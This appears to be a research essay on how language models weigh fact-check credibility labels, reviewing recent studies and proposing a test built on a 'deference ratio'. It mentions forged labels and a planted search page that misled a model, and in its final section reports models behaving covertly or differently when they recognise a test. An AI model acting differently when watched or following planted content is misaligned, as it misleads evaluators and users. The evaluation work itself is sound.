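| o3-mini (January 2025) | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning (February 2025) | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (March 2025) | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
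| o4-mini (April 2025) | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do much better, but the contrast between the first two tasks is still informative. OpenAI's o3 almost always believed Britannica over fan fiction, but it repeated the fan fiction almost every time nothing contradicted it. It could tell which of two sources was better without recognising when a single source was too weak to rely on.

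The answer format probably made the results on the first task look worse than they were. The prompt allowed only an answer or "I don't know", so a model couldn't give the accurate and useful reply that a fan-fiction story puts the agency's budget at $9.5 billion.

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, took questions from real conversations with chatbots, gave them to three models with web search, and looked up the sites the models retrieved in Media Bias/Fact Check. For factual questions, 77.0% of the informational sites that GPT-5.4 retrieved had a high credibility score, compared with 67.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

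That score measures which pages a model finds, not how it uses them. Turning on search clearly improved factual accuracy only for Gemini, from 0.867 to 0.916, although Gemini retrieved the smallest share of highly rated sites. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates the pages that AI answers cite on eight measures of quality, but it also doesn't measure how a model uses those pages.

A test that scores models against outlet ratings also can't detect when a rating is wrong. A model will lose points for relying on a good newspaper with an undeserved low score. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images judge news outlets, therefore treats agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check as agreement with one contested professional standard, not as proof of good judgement.

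*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) contains the closest existing test to what a developer would need. In one part, two sources in a fictional scenario disagree. One was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. Zhang and colleagues then swap the records and check whether the model changes its answer.

GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the source with the better record at least 99.5% of the time. But the swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice in every scenario and had no net effect on Qwen's choices. It shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 6. As in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, a model's stated view of its sources did not reliably predict which one it followed.

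Taken at face value, the two records favour the better source by 7 to 1, so GPT-6 Sol was right to follow it. But a choice between two answers doesn't show how sure the model was. It would choose the same answer whether it was 51% or 99% confident, while the records justify about 88%.

### A proposed test

None of these tests includes a verdict label that is wrong, forged or about another claim. Su and colleagues' flip rate and Ashkinaze and colleagues' Learn2Discern measure how labels or outlet names change a model's output, but neither provides a known error rate for calculating how much the output should have changed. The design proposed below would fill that gap, but nobody appears to have run it.

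The test starts with 300 claims about invented places, for example, that bus fares in a town have risen faster than prices. Each claim has a true version and a false version. Each version appears on a web page with one of three levels of evidence: a bare assertion, a few figures without a source, or the complete official tables of fares and prices. In the false version, the complete tables contradict the claim.

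The page has no label, a "true" label or a "false" label. Each label is verified, unverifiable or forged, which makes seven label conditions, including the page with no label. With two truth values and three levels of evidence, each claim has 42 versions, and the whole test has 12,600 prompts.

The prompt also has to state how reliable the labels are, because otherwise there is no right answer to compare the model's answer with. Suppose the prompt states that the issuer labels 90% of false claims and 2% of true claims "false", and labels everything else "true". The table gives the shift in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that each label should cause.

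| Origin of the label | What the prompt says | Shift for "false" | Shift for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The issuer's own site has this verdict | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Unverifiable | 30% of such labels are forged, and the forger tossed a coin for each | 1.56 | 1.34 |
| Forged | Someone attached this label after tossing a coin | 0 | 0 |

The "true" label should get less weight because this issuer also gives it to 10% of false claims. It gives the label to 98% of true claims, so the likelihood ratio is 9.8 in favour of the claim.

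The coin toss matters because the target of zero applies only when a forged label is independent of the truth. On a real page, an invented "true" rating is a good reason to distrust the rest of the content.

The prompt should carry the verification result in a field that page authors can't write to. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, prove that a model can't tell from a message's text which of two sources it came from if either could have produced that text. Some test pages should therefore include the word "verified" in their own text, and the model should treat these labels as unverifiable.

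Another set of pages should carry genuine labels that apply to a different claim from the one being tested. For example, the issuer may have checked fares from a different year. If the truth of one claim is unrelated to the truth of the other, the target shift is again zero.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each comparison should use two prompts that differ in only one factor. If the forged label in one prompt appears lower on the page than the verified label in the other, the tester can't tell whether forgery or position changed the model's answer.

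A document's position alone can have a large effect on whether a model relies on it. In the SMeL Test, GPT-4o tended to rely on the later of two conflicting documents, while Llama 3.3 70B tended to rely on the earlier one. Search rank matters too. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-4o read a planted page at the top of the results, stopped searching and gave the page's false figure with 90% confidence, although three accurate articles were available. The test should keep search rank fixed and swap the order of documents so that the effect of order averages out.

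A developer who uses similar material for training should keep some kinds of change only for the test, because improvement on a practised change may not carry over to others. When Su and colleagues supplemented trust-swap augmentation with a reward for matching verdicts, the reward seemed to help slightly on the swap the model had practised, with flips falling by 1.60 points instead of 1.12. But when they lowered each rating by one level, a change not included in training, the version with the reward did 0.99 points worse than the version without it. In the proposed test, the developer could train on verified and forged labels and keep the mismatched claims for testing.

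### The deference ratio

The prompts state how far each label should move the model, so a single number can compare the actual movement with the right one:

deference ratio = (log-odds after the label − log-odds before it) / ln(likelihood ratio of the label)

Both parts of the fraction use the odds that the claim is false if the label is "false", and the odds that it is true if the label is "true". The target is 1. A lower number means the model gives the label too little weight, which psychologists call conservatism when people do it, and a higher number means it gives the label too much.

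A verified "false" label with a likelihood ratio of 45 should raise the model's log-odds that the claim is false by ln 45, or 3.81. If the model's probability that the claim is false rises from 50% to 75%, its odds rise from 1 to 3, and its log-odds rise by ln 3, or 1.10. The deference ratio is the actual shift divided by the right shift, which here is 1.10/3.81, or 0.29.

| Belief that the claim is false, starting from 50% | Shift in log-odds | Deference ratio |
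|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.58 |
| 97.8% | 3.81 | 1.00 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.81 |

Log-odds make it possible to compare models that start from different beliefs. The same label should take one model from 50% to 97.8% and another from 10% to 83%. These rises of 48 and 73 percentage points are both shifts of 3.81 in log-odds. Percentage points can also mislead in other ways. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that models revised a patient's risk more after bad news than after equally strong good news. With weak evidence, part of this gap arose because the starting estimates left more room to rise than to fall.

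The ratio assumes that the model keeps its earlier belief and adds the label to it. Kawada and Kellis found that models often don't. In arithmetic problems, nine open models gave their own initial leanings only 0.20 to 0.65 of the proper weight once someone else proposed an answer. Suppose a model does the same with labels, using a weight of 0.4. If it starts at 10%, even a message it otherwise ignores will raise its estimate to 29%, so a label with no effect of its own would produce a deference ratio of 0.35.

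Any extra text can change a model's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant material to their prompts, the effect of document order on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 41.8 to 16.0 points. A tester can separate the effect of a label's content from the effect of added text by running a control in which the label is replaced with a notice that the issuer hasn't checked the claim. The tester then measures how much the model's belief in the claim differs between the label and the notice.

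With enough data, the tester can also estimate separate weights for the earlier belief and the new evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) did this with human subjects. Their stated beliefs drifted towards 50%, but they also overreacted to informative signals. A single ratio could have averaged these opposite errors and looked nearly right.

Averaging across prompts has the same problem. A model that ignores half of the labels and gives the other half twice the proper weight has an average ratio of 1. The results should therefore include the spread of the ratios, or their average distance from 1.

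The ratio is undefined for forged labels, because their target shift is ln 1, which is zero. It is also unreliable for weak labels. A "half true" label with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 should cause a shift of 0.26, so a measurement error of 0.1 would change the ratio by almost 0.4. In both cases, it is better to report the measured shift next to its target.

For forecasts, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that asking a model directly for a log-likelihood ratio gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign. Asking a model how strong it thinks a label is could fail in the same way. Calculating the shift from the model's beliefs before and after it sees the label avoids this problem.

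### Errors that overall accuracy hides

A model can get high accuracy by following every label, as long as most labels are right. Suppose a test has 1,000 labels, of which 900 are valid and correct, 50 are the issuer's honest mistakes, and 50 are forgeries that contradict the truth. One model always follows the label, while another sometimes overrules it after reading the page.

| Type of label | Errors by the model that always obeys | Errors by the model that sometimes overrules |
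|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct (900) | 0 | 60 |
| Genuine but wrong (50) | 50 | 25 |
| Forged (50) | 50 | 15 |
| All labels (1,000) | 100 | 100 |

Both models are 90% accurate. If forgers made 300 of the 1,000 labels and the rest stayed in the same proportions, the obedient model's accuracy would fall to 66% and the other model's to 85%. Testers could not predict these drops from accuracy scores measured when there were few forgeries.

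The results should give three separate error rates: for genuine labels that are wrong, for forged labels, and for valid labels that the model wrongly rejects. The third rate is necessary because a model can resist every forgery by rejecting every label. Chen and colleagues point out that attack success rates miss this failure. The test should also count abstentions separately from wrong answers, since they do different harm.

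A model that errs because a genuine label is wrong may still have weighed the label correctly. If the page only asserts its claim and a verified label marks it false, a perfectly calibrated model will reach 97.8% confidence that the claim is false, and it will be wrong whenever the issuer is. If the page includes the full official tables, however, the model should work out the answer from them and overrule the label. Evaluators should therefore compare the model's error rate with the rate that Bayes' rule would produce on the same prompts.

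Fifty forged labels are too few to measure a model's error rate precisely. A measured rate of 30% could easily be off by 13 points. With 300 labels, the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

The results should also include the Brier score, because the deference ratio measures only the change in belief. A model can respond to a label perfectly and still end up wrong if its initial estimate was bad. A large change in belief isn't a sign of accuracy either. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the model whose beliefs moved most in response to evidence, a version of Qwen3 without reasoning, also had the worst Brier score.

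Tests should report results for "true" and "false" labels separately. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports that one fact-checking model followed 85.6% of explanations that refuted a claim, but only 26.6% of those that supported one. The study suggests that the model had learned to expect claims under scrutiny to be false. A model with that bias could seem well calibrated on "false" labels while nearly ignoring "true" ones.

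### Stated and revealed confidence

The deference ratio requires a probability, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model for it, but small models often give useless answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If a model reports 99% before and after every label, its deference ratio is zero, even if the label changed its underlying confidence.

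The tester can instead use the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token, comparing "false" with "true" at the point where the model gives its verdict. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that in four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After calibration, token probabilities followed correctness more closely than stated confidence did.

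Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. The tester can instead ask for a verdict many times and count the answers, but this works poorly when the probability is close to 0% or 100%. If all 100 answers are "false", the model's probability for "false" could be 97% or 99.99%, and the log-odds calculated from the count are infinite.

Another option is to infer the model's confidence from whether it gives a verdict or passes. Suppose it gains one point for a correct verdict, loses nine for a wrong one and gets nothing for passing. It should give a verdict only if it is at least 90% sure. If the penalty is 99 points, the threshold rises to 99%. A model that starts from 50% and gives the verified "false" label its proper weight will answer in the first case and pass in the second.

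Such decisions are also worth testing because they can differ from a model's answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content. The models gave the false answers 95.8–100% of the time when asked directly. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true content. Later training on the truth corrected the models' answers but not their decisions.

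A model can also recognise a bad answer and still adopt it. In logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found models that correctly judged a proposed answer invalid when asked only to check it, but adopted it 93–100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. A test that only has the model judge whether a label is genuine could therefore miss a forged label's effect on the final answer. The test should also have the model answer the user's question in a separate conversation.

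### Several languages and disputed claims

A model may weigh an English "false" correctly but misjudge the equivalent label in Swahili or Japanese. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* notes that the quality of models' fact-checking varies considerably between languages and that models sometimes refuse to classify a claim. WildSEEK covers only English questions. For the proposed test, translators can put the same invented claims, labels and error rates into each language, so the target shifts stay the same. They must check that the translated labels are equally strong, because one language's word for "misleading" may be closer in meaning to "fraudulent" than another's.

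Invented claims have the advantage that the test's designers decide what is true, whereas real claims are often true only at a certain date or under a certain definition. To deal with this, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, fixed the date, conditions and permitted sources for judging each of 1,913 Japanese claims. A test of labels on real claims should do the same, and preferably use claims that official records later settled.

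When experts still disagree about a claim after all of this is fixed, the test shouldn't count either verdict as correct. It can still check whether the model reports the label accurately, names the issuer and tells the user about the disagreement.

### Models that recognise a test

A prompt about a made-up town, with a label that a forger assigned by coin toss, looks like a test. Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models sometimes suspected the SMeL Test's facts were fictional. A model that recognises a test might check labels more carefully than it would for a real user, in which case the results would overstate how well it handles labels in ordinary use.

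Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Both findings can hold. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from experiments on 37 open models that recognising a test and acting differently are separate abilities. Neither finding concerns credibility labels, so it is unknown how recognising the test would affect a model's use of them.

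*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software that estimates how easily models recognise a benchmark as a test. If models easily recognise the invented pages as a test, the tester can make the same label changes on copies of real pages and compare the results.

The target is less exact for real pages because nobody knows the precise likelihood ratio of a "false" label from AFP. If it lies between 10 and 99, the right shift in log-odds is between 2.3 and 4.6. That range is too wide to distinguish a good model from a slightly better one, but it would still show that a model that moves only from 50% to 75%, a shift of 1.1, gives the label too little weight.
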